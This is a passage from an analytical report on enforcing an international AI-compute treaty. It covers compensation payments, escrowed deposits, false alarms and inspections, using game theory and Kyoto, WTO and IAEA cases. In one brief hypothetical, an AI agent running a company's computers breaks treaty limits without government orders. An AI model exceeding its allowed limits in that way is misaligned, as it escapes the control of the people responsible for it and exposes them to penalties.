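No court can make a major power hand over money or chips. A government that has broken the agreement will pay only if paying and returning to restraint leaves it better off than refusing and racing. This limits how much compensation a treaty can demand.

### The most a violator will pay

Suppose the violator pays F now and both sides then go back to restraint. With Gan's payoffs, repeated every period as in the earlier illustration, its total is 2.5/(1 − δ) − F. If it refuses and both sides race from then on, its total is 1.0/(1 − δ). It therefore pays only if

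F ≤ (2.5 − 1.0)/(1 − δ) = 1.5/(1 − δ).

The payment F must also outweigh the 0.7 the violator gained by cheating. Since the violator pays one period later, F must be at least 0.7/δ.

| δ | Smallest payment that deters | Largest payment a violator would make |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 2.33 | 2.14 |

If governments are patient, a treaty can choose from a wide range of payments that would work. If δ is below about 0.32, no payment works. The threat to race forever stops deterring at the same point, because a violator that pays the maximum ends up exactly as badly off as in a permanent race. So a payment can't deter a government that is too impatient to be deterred by a credible threat.

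A government's δ can fall quickly even if the government itself doesn't change. Suppose it values next year 95 percent as much as this year and sees a 16 percent chance that somebody will win the race before then. Its δ is 0.95 × 0.84, or about 0.8. If news from the laboratories raises that chance to 47 percent, its δ drops to about 0.5, and the ceiling on what it would pay drops from 7.5 to 3. It would then refuse a payment of 5 that it would have made before the news. If a breakout had already settled the race, it would pay nothing.

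Letting the violator pay in instalments doesn't solve this. A state that owes something in every future period gets less from restraint, so it has less to lose by cheating again. At a δ of 0.5, it would cheat again if it owed more than 0.8 per period. Paying 0.8 in every period forever is worth only 1.6 today, while the same state would pay up to 3 at once.

### Canada's exit from Kyoto

Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol shows what happens when the ceiling is close to zero. Canada had agreed to keep its average emissions in 2008–2012 at 6 percent below their 1990 level, but in 2009 they were about 17 percent above it. It could still have complied by buying allowances from countries with a surplus. Peter Kent, the environment minister, put the cost of that at about 14 billion Canadian dollars, or 1,600 dollars per family, when he announced in December 2011 that Canada would withdraw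 instead.

The Kyoto Protocol let members leave on one year's notice. Canada's withdrawal took effect on December 15, 2012, sixteen days before the first commitment period ended. The protocol's penalty would only have tightened Canada's next target, and Canada had already said it would not accept another target.

Canada lost very little by leaving, far less than 14 billion dollars. No other member threatened to raise its emissions in response, and the two largest emitters, China and the United States, had no binding targets under the protocol.

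In an AI agreement between two powers, a violator should lose much more by leaving, because the other side would probably start to race. But if the violator knows that the victim is too worried about catastrophe to race, refusing to pay gives it 3.2 per period instead of 1.0. That is more than the 2.5 it gets from restraint, so it won't pay anything. A treaty clause saying that debts survive withdrawal only helps if someone can collect them.

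### When the violator refuses

The treaty has to specify what happens if the violator refuses to pay. Mutual racing is the obvious choice, but it only postpones the temptation to forgive, because both sides would rather drop the demand for compensation than race. A violator that expects the demand to be dropped has no reason to pay.

Baliga and Evans (2000), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, show that larger fines alone don't help. If both sides were supposed to keep restraining themselves whatever happened, a state could cheat in every period, ignore every fine, and get 3.2 each time. So the punishment must at some point make the two sides worse off in total, and the difficulty is making the violator bear the whole loss.

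*Renegotiation Proof Relational Contracts* deters walking out by following a refusal to pay with one costly round and then a second, lower fine. Suppose δ is 0.8 and the treaty sets the first fine at 3. If the violator refuses to pay, both sides race for one period. The violator then owes 2, and both sides return to restraint once it has paid.

The violator can either pay 3 now or refuse, lose 1.5 in a period of racing, and pay 2 one period later, which is worth 1.6 now. Refusing would leave it 3.1 worse off, so it pays the 3. The victim also loses 1.5 from racing, but it expects a payment worth 1.6, so it would rather race for one period than forgive. If the violator refuses the second fine too, the same round starts again, much as Farrell and Maskin restart the punishment of a player who resists it.

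This works only for fairly patient governments. The victim prefers the round of racing only if it receives at least 1.5/δ afterwards, and the violator will pay at most 1.5/(1 − δ). Both conditions can hold only if δ is at least 1/2. *Renegotiation Proof Relational Contracts* derives the same threshold for every prisoner's dilemma in which the combined payoff is no higher when one side races than when both do.

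In Gan's example, the total payoff is 3.8 when one side races alone and 2.0 when both race, so the treaty could punish a refusal to pay with asymmetric restraint, in which the victim races while the violator holds back. The victim would get 3.2 and wouldn't need the threat of a second fine to carry out the punishment. The risk of catastrophe in that period would also be half what it is when both race. But a government that had just refused to pay would have to hold back while its rival advanced, and a victim reluctant to race would gain nothing from this.

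Another weakness of the round of mutual racing is that both governments would badly want to avoid it. Under the treaty with fines of 3 and 2, the violator would pay up to 3.1 to cancel the race, and the victim would accept anything above 0.1. If they usually settled for 0.5, the violator would benefit from refusing the original demand. The model avoids this problem partly by allowing payments only at the start of each period, so a player that has refused can't then pay to cancel the punishment. Two governments, however, could agree on such a payment at any time.

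A larger second fine would help. If the violator owed 7 after the round of racing, the victim would gain 4.1 by going through with the round, so it would settle for no less. Refusing would then leave the violator worse off than paying the original 3, even if the two sides always settled. But the fine can't exceed 7.5, or the violator would prefer to race forever.

Baliga and Evans use a harsher version. The violator pays a fine during one unfavorable round, and in every later period it hands over nearly everything it gains from the agreement. They prove that this arrangement lets patient players sustain any efficient division of the gains and is strongly renegotiation-proof. But they assume that in each period both players have wealth worth more than three times the largest payoff in the game. With Gan's numbers, measured from what a state gets in a race, that threshold would be 6.6 per period.

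They also concede that a punished player might refuse the punishment as unfair, even if refusing leaves it worse off. They answer that the player accepted the terms voluntarily and then broke them. That answer seems weak for governments, since the leaders who have to pay may not be those who signed. A permanent tribute would also give every later government a popular reason to leave the treaty.

A violator that compensates its victim in chips also weakens its own position in later disputes, because it will do worse if the race resumes. In *Reconciling Relational Contracting and Hold-up* (2023), Goldlücke and Kranz argue that the usual models, even those that require renegotiation-proofness, miss how today's actions change each side's future bargaining position. If the violator's payoff from racing falls from 1.0 to 0.8, for example, the most that the victim could extract from it in a later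 dispute rises from 7.5 to 8.5 at a δ of 0.8. A government that foresees this will resist giving up chips more than their price would suggest, and may offer money instead.

### Fines and retaliation in trade agreements

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) also have no court that can seize a government's money. When one of them breaks the rules and won't stop, the injured country may raise tariffs against it, but this also hurts its own consumers. Some developing countries have proposed fines instead, partly because they import too little for their tariffs to have much effect on a large economy.

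Limão and Saggi (2008), in *Tariff Retaliation versus Financial Compensation in the Enforcement of International Trade Agreements*, find that a fine compensates the victim more efficiently than a tariff, but the violator has to choose to pay it. If only the threat of tariffs makes the violator pay, fines produce no more cooperation than tariffs alone. As in the AI example, this is because no country will pay a fine larger than what it would lose if the agreement broke down.

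The threat behind the fine may be weak. Vidigal and Coelho (2025), in *Enforcing Trade Rules Without a Sheriff*, write that even when the WTO's dispute system worked as designed, countries rarely managed to retaliate effectively, especially small economies facing large ones.

The two sides could instead post bonds, which are deposits they lose if they cheat. If they exchange deposits, the effect depends on whether they are equals. Suppose the United States and China each gave the other 10 billion dollars to hold. A government that cheated would forfeit its own 10 billion but could keep the other's. Limão and Saggi conclude that such an exchange between similar countries adds nothing to the threat of retaliation.

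Posting bonds can help when countries are unequal in size. In *Size Inequality, Coordination Externalities and International Trade Agreements* (2011), Limao and Saggi study one large country that trades with several small ones. The small countries could hurt the large one by raising tariffs together, but doing so also hurts them, so each prefers to leave it to the others. This lets the large country get away with higher tariffs. If it posts a larger bond than they do, it has more to lose by cheating. The small countries are then tempted to provoke a breakdown and keep its bond, but the prospect of losing the agreement stops them if they are patient enough.

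If an agreement combines bonds with fines, the large country can post a smaller bond, and the small countries don't need to post one. But the fines have no effect unless the large country posts a bond.

In an AI agreement with many members, most could never threaten to race but would still suffer from a catastrophe. A deposit from each major power would give them some leverage, but the major powers would have little reason to volunteer one. In the trade model, the large country may prefer the agreement without bonds, so the others have to offer it a payment or more generous terms. In an AI treaty, the offer could be a larger compute quota.

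### Deposits held by a third party

If a neutral third party holds the deposits, the result changes even for two equal powers, because a cheater can no longer keep its rival's deposit. Saggi and Limão note in an earlier version of their paper on compensation (2006) that bonds posted with a third party don't need to be backed by retaliation. Chile proposed such an escrow scheme for its trade agreement with the United States, according to their later paper.

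Escrow also removes the temptation to forgive, because the victim would lose every dollar that it let the violator have back.

The deposit must be large enough for the worst response the violator can expect from the victim. The table shows the smallest deposit that deters cheating in the repeated version of Gan's example, if the violator loses the deposit one period after the breach.

| What happens after the breach | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.5 |
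|---|---|---|
| Both race forever | None needed | None needed |
| Both return to restraint | 0.88 | 1.4 |
| The violator keeps racing and the victim doesn't respond | 4.38 | 2.8 |

A victim reluctant to race therefore needs a much larger deposit.

A deposit can also exceed what a violator would agree to pay after being caught. In Gan's original game, the payment needed to deter cheating passed that limit after 18.9 months and reached 1.86 at month 24. If the custodian already held that much, the violator would lose it whether or not it cooperated, so it might as well return to restraint. The agreement could then last beyond month 18.9, if both governments had been willing to deposit that much in advance.

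If the deposit is money, the custodian could be an institution such as the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, whose members include both countries' central banks. It would need instructions to release the deposit when an agreed panel decides it should, because either government could block a payment that required its consent. How the panel should treat a state that denies the breach is a separate problem.

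China would worry about seizure if the deposit were in dollars, since the United States can block payments through its banks. In 2022, Western governments froze about 300 billion dollars of the Russian central bank's reserves. Gold in a neutral country's vault would be safer from such a freeze, but that country could still give in to pressure. Dividing the deposit among several countries would limit how much any one of them could hand over.

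The 1981 agreement that ended the hostage crisis between Iran and the United States is a partial precedent. It created a billion-dollar account, held by a subsidiary of the Dutch central bank, to pay American claimants who won awards against Iran. Iran had to top up the account whenever the balance fell below 500 million dollars, which it did for about a decade and then stopped. A custodian can guarantee payment only from money it already holds. Once a violator has lost its deposit, posting a new one is voluntary, so the ceiling on voluntary payments applies again.

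Chips could be held as a deposit in a data center in a third country. Their owner would use them for permitted work, but if it broke the agreement, they would go to the victim. The host might try to seize the chips, but if they needed regularly renewed operating licenses, they would soon stop working for the host. The owner would have to leave its licensing keys with the custodian, because otherwise it could disable the chips as it left the treaty. It would also have to add to the deposit regularly as its computing power grew.

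### Does payment bring cooperation back?

The ceiling so far assumes that restraint will certainly resume after the payment. If the violator sees only a 60 percent chance of this and expects a race otherwise, the most it will pay at a δ of 0.8 falls from 7.5 to 4.5. It therefore matters whether victims go back to cooperating once a violator has paid.

*When Talk Is Not Cheap* (Bottom, Gibson and colleagues, 2002) tested this with students who played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for a chance to win 10 dollars. The students thought they were playing against each other, but their opponent was a computer program. It cooperated for 5 or 15 rounds, then defected for several rounds in a row. Then it apologized and proposed that they cooperate again.

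Some students got only these words. Others also got an offer of asymmetric restraint, meaning one or two rounds in which the program would cooperate and let them defect. The researchers then announced that five rounds remained and counted how often the students cooperated in them. This is a demanding test because selfish players who know when the game will end have no reason to cooperate.

| The program's offer | Cooperative choices in the last five rounds | Students who never cooperated in them |
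|---|---|---|
| Words only | 2.16 | 40% |
| One round of penance | 3.50 | 11% |
| Two rounds of penance | 3.32 | 15% |

Penance clearly worked better than words, but doubling it from one round to two made no significant difference. Even two rounds didn't cover the students' losses, partly because they had kept cooperating for about two rounds, on average, after the betrayal. Bottom and colleagues suggest that penance mattered mainly as a sign of commitment.

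Some students could choose how much penance to ask for. When the program asked them "What will it take for you to cooperate again?", most asked for nothing and then seldom cooperated. The researchers suspected that this question put the burden on the victim, so they recruited 40 more students and changed it to "What can I do to get you to cooperate again?" On average, these students asked for only 1.45 rounds of penance and cooperated in 3.85 of the last five rounds, more than any other group. This comparison is less reliable than the others because the researchers added the group later.

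The experiment didn't test whether a violator would agree to pay, since a program made every offer. It also doesn't show that small payments are enough for a treaty, because a small payment may satisfy the victim and still leave cheating profitable. For the same reason, a treaty should probably fix the amount in advance instead of letting the victim name it after an apology.

Cooperation was also unusually attractive in this game, because betraying a cooperative partner earned only 4 points instead of 3.6, and mutual defection earned almost nothing. Bottom and colleagues expect words alone to work less well when cooperation is riskier and less profitable, as it would be between rival AI powers.

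Later experiments support the idea that the victim looks for a sign of repentance. *Understanding the Effects of Substantive Responses on Trust Following a Transgression* (2011) reports that penance and regulation (measures that constrain the offender's future behavior) can repair trust to the extent that people see them as evidence of repentance.

If an escrow custodian automatically hands the violator's deposit to the victim, the victim is compensated but learns nothing about the violator's intentions. A treaty could first give the violator a few weeks to pay 3 voluntarily, and make it forfeit its deposit of 4 only if it didn't. But paying 3 to avoid losing 4 is still weak evidence of a change of heart. Opening more sites to inspectors than the treaty required would be better evidence, and would also help the victim find out whether there was another hidden cluster.

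## Would a state that denies cheating accept penance?

All of this assumes that everyone knows who broke the limits. A government that inspectors accuse will probably deny the charge, and it may be telling the truth. A treaty has to deal with three kinds of suspected state:

- a government that has cheated and denies it
- a government that has complied, but that inspectors have flagged by mistake
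- a government that ordered nothing, but whose country is home to a company, or an AI agent running a company's computers, that broke the limits

When an alarm goes off, inspectors often can't tell whether the government cheated knowingly, didn't know about the violation, or did nothing wrong, and a guilty government will claim one of the last two. The payment therefore has to deter guilty governments while still being one that an innocent government would rather make than leave the agreement.

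### How false alarms raise the payment

Suppose inspectors flag a cheater with probability β in each period and a compliant state with probability α, and a flagged state pays F one period later. A state that cheats gains g and expects to pay δβF. A state that complies still expects to pay δαF, because it may suffer a false alarm. Cheating doesn't pay if

g ≤ δ(β − α)F.

If alarms went off as often for compliant states as for cheaters, no payment, however large, would deter cheating, because a state would expect to owe the same amount whether or not it cheated.

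In the repeated version of Gan's game, g is 0.7. Suppose δ is 0.8 and inspectors flag 32 percent of cheaters, the break-even chance of discovery in Gan's original game. Suppose they also flag 5 percent of compliant states. Then F must be at least 0.7/(0.8 × (0.32 − 0.05)), or about 3.2. The 5 percent figure is an assumption, since nobody has run such inspections yet.

| False alarms per period (α) | Smallest payment that deters |
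|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7 |
| 5% | 3.2 |
| 10% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 7.3 |
| 25% | 12.5 |

At this δ, a state would rather race forever than pay more than 7.5, so payments stop working when the false-alarm rate passes about 20 percent. More sensitive alarms don't necessarily help. If inspectors reacted to weaker evidence, and this raised β from 32 to 40 percent and α from 5 to 15 percent, the necessary payment would rise from 3.2 to 3.5.

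Work on detection often leaves out this cost. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers a government that hides a data center's electricity use behind an industrial site that uses at least five times as much. It assumes that a rational government hides a data center only if the chance of being caught times the penalty is less than the chance of escaping times the gain. Under that assumption and with the numbers above, any penalty over about 1.5 would deter such a government. The payment of 3.2 is larger partly because a compliant state also risks having to pay, and partly because the cheater here keeps its 0.7 even when inspectors catch it.

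### Why an innocent state might pay

If a falsely accused government pays 3.2 and restraint continues, its total is 12.5 − 3.2 = 9.3. If it refuses and both sides race from then on, its total is 5, so it does better to pay.

It can also expect to get the money back. If both states comply and inspectors are equally likely to flag either by mistake, each expects to pay 0.05 × 3.2 = 0.16 per period and to receive the same amount. The payments cancel on average, so each state's expected total over time is 12.5, the same as without false alarms.

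Racing after each alarm would hurt both states, and neither would recover its losses. Suppose the two states race forever once inspectors have flagged either of them. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent for each state, they have a 64 percent chance of racing within ten periods even if neither cheats. The agreement is then worth only 10.4 to each state at the start, instead of 12.5.

A milder joint punishment would reduce this loss but not remove it. Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, works through an example with the same payoffs as Farrell and Maskin's table, where cooperation is worth 2 to each player. Both players see the same signal, which is more likely to be bad if somebody has cheated. After a bad signal, a lottery decides whether they keep cooperating or stop forever. With the error rates above, the most each player can average is 2 − 0.05/0.27, or about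 1.81. Greater patience doesn't raise this figure, because more patient players need only a smaller chance of ending cooperation but lose more when it ends.

Wolitzky then gives each player a separate signal and lets them pay each other. A player whose own signal is bad pays the other, and cooperation ends only if someone refuses to pay. Players who are patient enough average the full payoff of 2.

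But the payments cancel out only over the long run. Over ten periods, there is a 48 percent chance that one state will suffer at least one false alarm and the other none. The government that has paid will struggle to persuade its public that the system is fair.

The error rates may also differ. A country with many private data centers and poor records could set off more false alarms than one where the state runs everything. If inspectors wrongly flag A 10 percent of the time and B only 2 percent, payments large enough to deter each of them would cost A a net of about 0.34 per period, nearly a quarter of what it gains from the agreement. B could compensate A by paying it that amount each period. Because this payment would be fixed and wouldn't depend on alarms, it wouldn't weaken either side's reason to comply.

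The victim also has to collect from states that it believes are innocent. If the payment deters cheating, nearly every state that inspectors flag will have complied. But if the victim excused every state it believed, a cheater could avoid paying by convincing the victim that it was innocent. A payment makes it easier for the victim to be strict, because it gains from collecting whether or not the other side is guilty. If the victim had threatened to race instead, believing that the alarm was false would give it one more reason to forgive.

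### Evidence that shows who cheated

Payments can replace joint punishment only if the evidence distinguishes one party's cheating from the other's. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) gives the general result for players who see only a public outcome that is imperfect evidence of what each of them did. Very patient players can sustain any feasible result that gives each of them more than it could secure alone, provided that the evidence meets certain conditions. The main condition is that cheating by one player must never produce the same probabilities of public outcomes as cheating by another.

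The players don't need monetary payments, because later play can favor one side at the other's expense, as asymmetric restraint does. For patient players, this works almost as well as a payment.

Wolitzky's version with one signal fails the condition because a bad signal is equally strong evidence of cheating by either player. If player 1 must compensate player 2 after a bad signal, player 1 has more reason to cooperate, but player 2 profits from bad signals and so has more reason to cheat. The players can deter each other only with a punishment that makes both worse off, which brings back the temptation to forgive.

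In AI agreements, a hidden cluster usually points to one country because it stands on that country's territory, but other evidence may not. Suppose a model that exceeds the limits appears anonymously online, and either country could have trained it. If the treaty made the United States pay China whenever this happened, China would gain from releasing such a model. Chips that vanish during a shipment from one country to the other pose the same problem, unless the treaty specifies in advance who is responsible for them at each stage. The treaty should therefore require payment only when the evidence points to one country, and use other evidence only to start an investigation.

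### When the two sides disagree about what happened

Game theorists have studied a strategy called contrite tit-for-tat, which is close to one round of asymmetric restraint. The strategy assigns each player a good or bad standing. A player in good standing loses it only by defecting against an opponent who is also in good standing. A contrite player defects only when it is in good standing and its opponent is in bad standing.

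If one of two contrite players defects by mistake, it falls into bad standing. In the next round it cooperates while the other defects, and it doesn't retaliate because that defection was justified. Both are then in good standing and cooperate again. Under ordinary tit-for-tat, where each player copies the other's last move, the same mistake would start a long series of retaliations.

Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, simulated populations in which successful strategies spread and new ones kept appearing. Players sometimes made the wrong move by accident, but always saw correctly what the other player had done. The researchers started 100 simulations with populations that always defected. When the temptation to defect was high, 79 of them ended with contrite tit-for-tat or strategies much like it.

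Contrition fails when a player misjudges what the other did. Suppose A wrongly believes that B has raced:

| Round | What A does | What B does | What A believes | What B believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restrains | Restrains | B has cheated | Nobody has cheated |
| 2 | Races | Restrains | B is making amends | A has cheated |
| 3 | Restrains | Races | B has cheated again | A is making amends |
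| 4 | Races | Restrains | B is making amends | A has cheated again |

This continues indefinitely, with each side believing that it is the victim. With Gan's payoffs, each side's payoff alternates between 3.2 and 0.6, which averages 1.9 instead of the 2.5 from restraint. The chance of catastrophe in each period is 0.2 instead of 0.1.

A breach that the government did not order resembles a mistaken move, which contrition can repair as long as the government admits what happened. A false alarm is a mistake of perception, so asking an innocent government to show contrition could begin the cycle in the table. A guilty government that denies everything looks the same as an innocent one from outside.

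Boerlijst and colleagues also describe strategies that recover from both kinds of error. A player using the Pavlov strategy cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the last round. After a misperception, one player defects alone, then both defect once, and then both cooperate again. The players never have to agree on who was at fault. But both sides race for one round during this recovery, which two governments would want to avoid. A rival that always races could also exploit a Pavlov player every second round.

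A better remedy for AI is to make a state's standing depend on something both sides can see. If the treaty says that a state owes a payment once inspectors flag a site, the two governments can agree on who owes what even if they never agree on what happened there. Both must accept the inspectors' flag as valid, though, and states have not always done so.

### North Korea in 1993

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programs to check that countries aren't secretly making weapons. In May 1992, North Korea gave the agency its first list of nuclear material. The list included a small amount of plutonium, which North Korea said it had separated from used reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes discrepancies that began to emerge in July 1992, when inspectors'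 samples of plutonium and waste didn't match each other or the declared history of the fuel.

The agency's head, Hans Blix, explained the problem to the UN Security Council in a statement published by the IAEA (1993). He compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves from different pairs, so the missing gloves had to be somewhere. The samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, but they couldn't show whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms.

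Two sites might have settled the matter. At one, agency officials had seen a one-story building containing military equipment, but satellite pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor that landscaping now hid. At the other, someone had piled earth over what looked like a waste store and planted trees on top.

Blix first asked for an informal visit, hoping North Korea would find this easier to accept than a formal "special inspection", which the agency had never demanded at an undeclared site. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and that the agency was relying on another country's intelligence. The agency answered that its own samples had raised the doubts, and offered arrangements to protect military secrets.

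On February 9, 1993, the agency formally requested a special inspection. On March 12, North Korea announced that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On April 1, the agency's board found the country in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council.

In its statement of March 12, the government gave reasons for refusing that would also apply to an AI treaty. It said that accepting the inspection would legitimize American spying and begin exposing all its military sites, since the United States would demand "one military site today and another tomorrow". It also complained that the agency had ignored the government's demand to inspect American bases in South Korea. An innocent government with military secrets could have used the same arguments, so the refusal alone did not prove guilt.

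The board found that North Korea had denied access it was obliged to give, and that the agency therefore couldn't rule out a diversion of nuclear material. It didn't claim to have proved that North Korea was making weapons. An AI treaty could copy this approach, because everyone can see whether a country let the inspectors in, even if it's uncertain whether the country has a hidden cluster.

### South Korea in 2004

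South Korea also began with refusals and denials. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), the country refused to let inspectors visit a laser laboratory in December 2002 and again in April 2003. In March 2004 it let them visit but not take samples, and it still maintained that its laser enrichment research had used no nuclear material.

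On August 23, 2004, South Korea told the agency that this was untrue. A new inspection agreement, in force since that February, required a fuller declaration. In it, South Korea disclosed that scientists at a state research institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. They had produced only 200 milligrams, enriched to about 10 percent on average and 77 percent at most.

Another experiment had taken much longer to come out. Inspectors had found traces of plutonium at a research reactor in Seoul in 1997. South Korea acknowledged nothing when the agency began to ask about them in 1999. It did not explain until March 2004 that scientists had tried to separate plutonium there in 1982.

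After August, South Korea cooperated actively. It received three teams of inspectors in just over two months and let them take samples, examine records, interview scientists and seal the dismantled equipment. But its August declaration was incomplete, and some of its work with uranium metal came to light only through the inspections.

The Irish Times' *South Korea made close to bomb-grade uranium* reported that the concealment could require the IAEA's board to refer the case to the Security Council. Instead, the board ended its discussion on November 26, three months after the disclosure. It called the failure to report the work a "serious concern" but noted that the quantities were small and welcomed South Korea's corrective actions and cooperation (IAEA, 2004).

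The two countries differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that a suspected state does better by cooperating. South Korea had made tiny quantities of nuclear material in experiments that seemed to be over, while North Korea might have been hiding enough plutonium for a weapon. Politics may also have helped South Korea. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) describes American officials who thought South Korea's violations were, if anything, worse than Iran's. Some of them were ready to send the case to the Security Council as a precedent to use against Iran. According to the article, the pressure for a referral went away because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran at the time.

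The United States and China would probably be closer to North Korea's position than to South Korea's, because each would see its accuser as a rival. Much of the evidence would also come from the accuser's satellites and spies. Blix could answer that the agency's own samples had raised the doubts, but inspectors can only give that answer if they can gather evidence themselves. Shih and colleagues, who include American and Chinese researchers, discuss how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. They would need such tools even more if an alarm meant that one had to compensate the other.

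Both cases also took a long time. Nearly nine months passed between the first inconsistencies in North Korea and the board's finding, and more than six years between the plutonium traces in Seoul and South Korea's explanation. In Gan's example, the response window a year into a pause is only 8.6 months, so a government that stalled for as long as North Korea did could finish its breakout before anyone ruled on the case.

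### What a payment would signal

A government that can afford a payment may still refuse to make it because others might take it as an admission of guilt. Other countries might then present their own claims.

With imperfect inspections, though, being flagged is weak evidence of guilt. Suppose one government in ten would cheat, and inspectors make errors at the rates above. Out of 1,000 governments, they would flag 32 of the 100 cheaters and 45 of the 900 that complied, so a flagged government would more likely be innocent than guilty. If every flagged government has to pay, observers learn nothing from the payment that they didn't already know from the flag. If governments pay only after a finding of guilt, paying amounts to confessing, and innocent governments have more reason to refuse.

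Paying could also look weak. A rival might conclude that the government gives in under pressure and accuse it again in bad faith. North Korea similarly feared that one demand would follow another. A fixed charge with a yearly maximum would limit what the rival could gain.

Paying may do the most harm at home, where opposition parties and the press would ask why the country was paying a rival for something it hadn't done. Suppose a government considers this embarrassment as bad as a payment of 2. It would still pay the 3.2, because the total of 5.2 is below its limit of 7.5. It would refuse if it considered the embarrassment worse than a payment of about 4.3.

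Embarrassment also helps to deter cheating, so a treaty could demand a smaller payment from governments that dislike paying. But the other side receives the payment, while nobody receives what a government loses through embarrassment. If the embarrassment of each false alarm lowers a government's payoff by 2, each side loses an average of 0.1 per period, and unlike the payments, these losses don't cancel out. Both sides therefore do better under a treaty that demands larger payments and makes milder accusations than under one that shames suspected states.

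A victim that isn't sure the other state cheated may also hesitate to race if that state refuses to pay. If the suspected state expects only a 40 percent chance of a race after refusing, and otherwise a return to restraint, the most it will pay falls from 7.5 to 3.0, which is less than the 3.2 needed to deter cheating. The treaty can reduce this problem by defining non-payment as the breach, so that the victim only has to check whether the money has arrived and can leave open whether the hidden cluster exists.

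### No-fault payments and small charges

Under a no-fault rule, a flagged state pays without admitting anything, and the treaty specifies that payment is not evidence of guilt. In Wolitzky's scheme, likewise, each player pays on a bad signal, whatever it actually did. A guilty government could keep denying everything while it paid, which is acceptable if the aim is to deter cheating and compensate the victim. But payment should not end the investigation, because a violator would gladly pay 3.2 to keep inspectors away from a nearly finished model.

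A treaty could also divide one large payment into small automatic charges. Suppose inspectors run 12 checks per period instead of one, each with the same error rates. A charge of 0.27 per failed check then deters cheating as well as a single charge of 3.2. A compliant state still expects to pay 0.16 per period, but if false alarms are independent, the standard deviation of its payments falls from about 0.7 to 0.2. Small charges would also attract less attention at home, and a government might come to treat them as a routine cost of membership.

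The assumption that each check is as informative as a single large one is optimistic. If monthly checks were half as good at separating cheaters from compliant states, each charge would have to be twice as large. Small charges also do little about a violation that could soon become decisive, so inspectors would still have to visit the site after a serious alarm.

### Inspection first, payment later

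An innocent state with nothing else to hide benefits if inspection comes before payment, because it can clear its name without paying. An innocent state with military secrets at the site might prefer to pay. A guilty state would also prefer to pay, so the treaty can't let a state pay to avoid inspection indefinitely.

The agreement could instead charge a state for refusing access, with the charge rising every week and a deadline after which the victim may drop its own limits. In Gan's example, a violator gains 0.7 in each period that it continues to cheat, so it would still profit from delaying if the charge per period were lower than that. An innocent government could use the first few weeks to remove sensitive equipment or negotiate how inspectors would work around it, but a guilty one could use them to hide evidence, though thousands of chips would be harder to move unseen than a few documents.

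Random inspections would make visits less insulting. If both countries received them regularly, a visit to a suspicious site could look like any other. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* estimates how many industrial sites inspectors would have to visit at random for a 95 percent chance of finding part of a hidden network.

### Refunds for the innocent

The suspected state could pay into an escrow account when the alarm goes off and get its money back if inspectors clear it. Suppose inspectors clear four out of five falsely accused states. The chance that a compliant state loses its money then falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, and the payment needed to deter cheating falls from 3.2 to 2.8.

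But inspectors might also clear some cheaters. If they cleared one in four, the necessary payment would rise to 3.8. Refunds reduce the necessary payment only if inspectors clear fewer than one cheater in eight.

The treaty would also need a clear standard for exoneration. A country can't prove that it has no secret data center. Koopmanschap and Barten write that even facilities with the computing power of 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out with full confidence, although hiding one that large would be difficult. They estimate that around a million chips may remain unaccounted for after further tracing. An accusation should therefore name a site or a gap in the records, and the state should get its money back once it has explained the site or gap.

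Even a cooperative government may be unable to do this. South Korea had dismantled its uranium metal laboratories in 1994, so the IAEA couldn't confirm how much they had produced, although the surviving records agreed with the declaration. A treaty could provide for a partial refund in such cases. It could also require data centers to keep their logs for several years, so that honest operators have evidence.

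### When nobody gave the order

South Korea said its government had neither known of nor authorized the experiments. Only the president of the research institute had approved the laser work, which involved about 14 scientists. Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures* adds that the research institute didn't tell the responsible ministry about the enrichment until June 2004. The IAEA said it would investigate further but still recorded the unreported work as South Korea's failure.

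An AI treaty should probably do the same. If it excused breaches that governments hadn't ordered, governments could ask companies to cheat without leaving a written order, or avoid finding out what the companies' AI agents were doing. If governments have to pay for every breach, they have a reason to supervise. With the payment of 3.2, a breach raises a government's expected payments by 0.7. A government that gains nothing from a company's breach would then spend up to 0.07 per period to reduce the chance of a breach by ten percentage points.

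If the government benefits from the breach, the minimum payment only cancels that benefit and gives the government no reason to spend money on supervision. The payment then has to be higher, or the government has to surrender whatever the company gained. It could recover the cost from the company, which would give the company a reason to control its own systems.

A government that discovers a breach it didn't order also needs a reason to report it. If it stays silent, it pays only if inspectors find out. Suppose the full payment is 4 and the chance of being flagged is 32 percent. A government that stayed silent would pay an average of 1.28, so it will report the breach if the charge for doing so is lower than that. But the charge has to be at least 1.08, or governments would cheat on purpose and then report themselves. A charge of 1.2, which is 30 percent of the full payment, would satisfy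 both conditions.

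## Does paying the victim invite false accusations?

Profit gives the victim a reason to collect penance, but also a reason to accuse a rival that has kept the limits. A false accusation comes from a government that knows its charge is untrue or doesn't much care, whereas an honest false alarm is an inspector's mistake.

The temptation to make a false accusation is greatest when the evidence is private intelligence. Suppose state B tells a treaty panel that a source inside A's government has described a hidden cluster. B can't name the source without endangering it, so the panel has to take much of the story on trust. Suppose also that the panel accepts 30 percent of invented stories, and that the credibility B loses when an accusation is rejected harms it as much as paying 1 would.

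| Payment if the panel accepts the accusation | B's expected gain from inventing one |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.40 |
| 2 | −0.10 |
| 3.2 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 7.5 | 1.55 |

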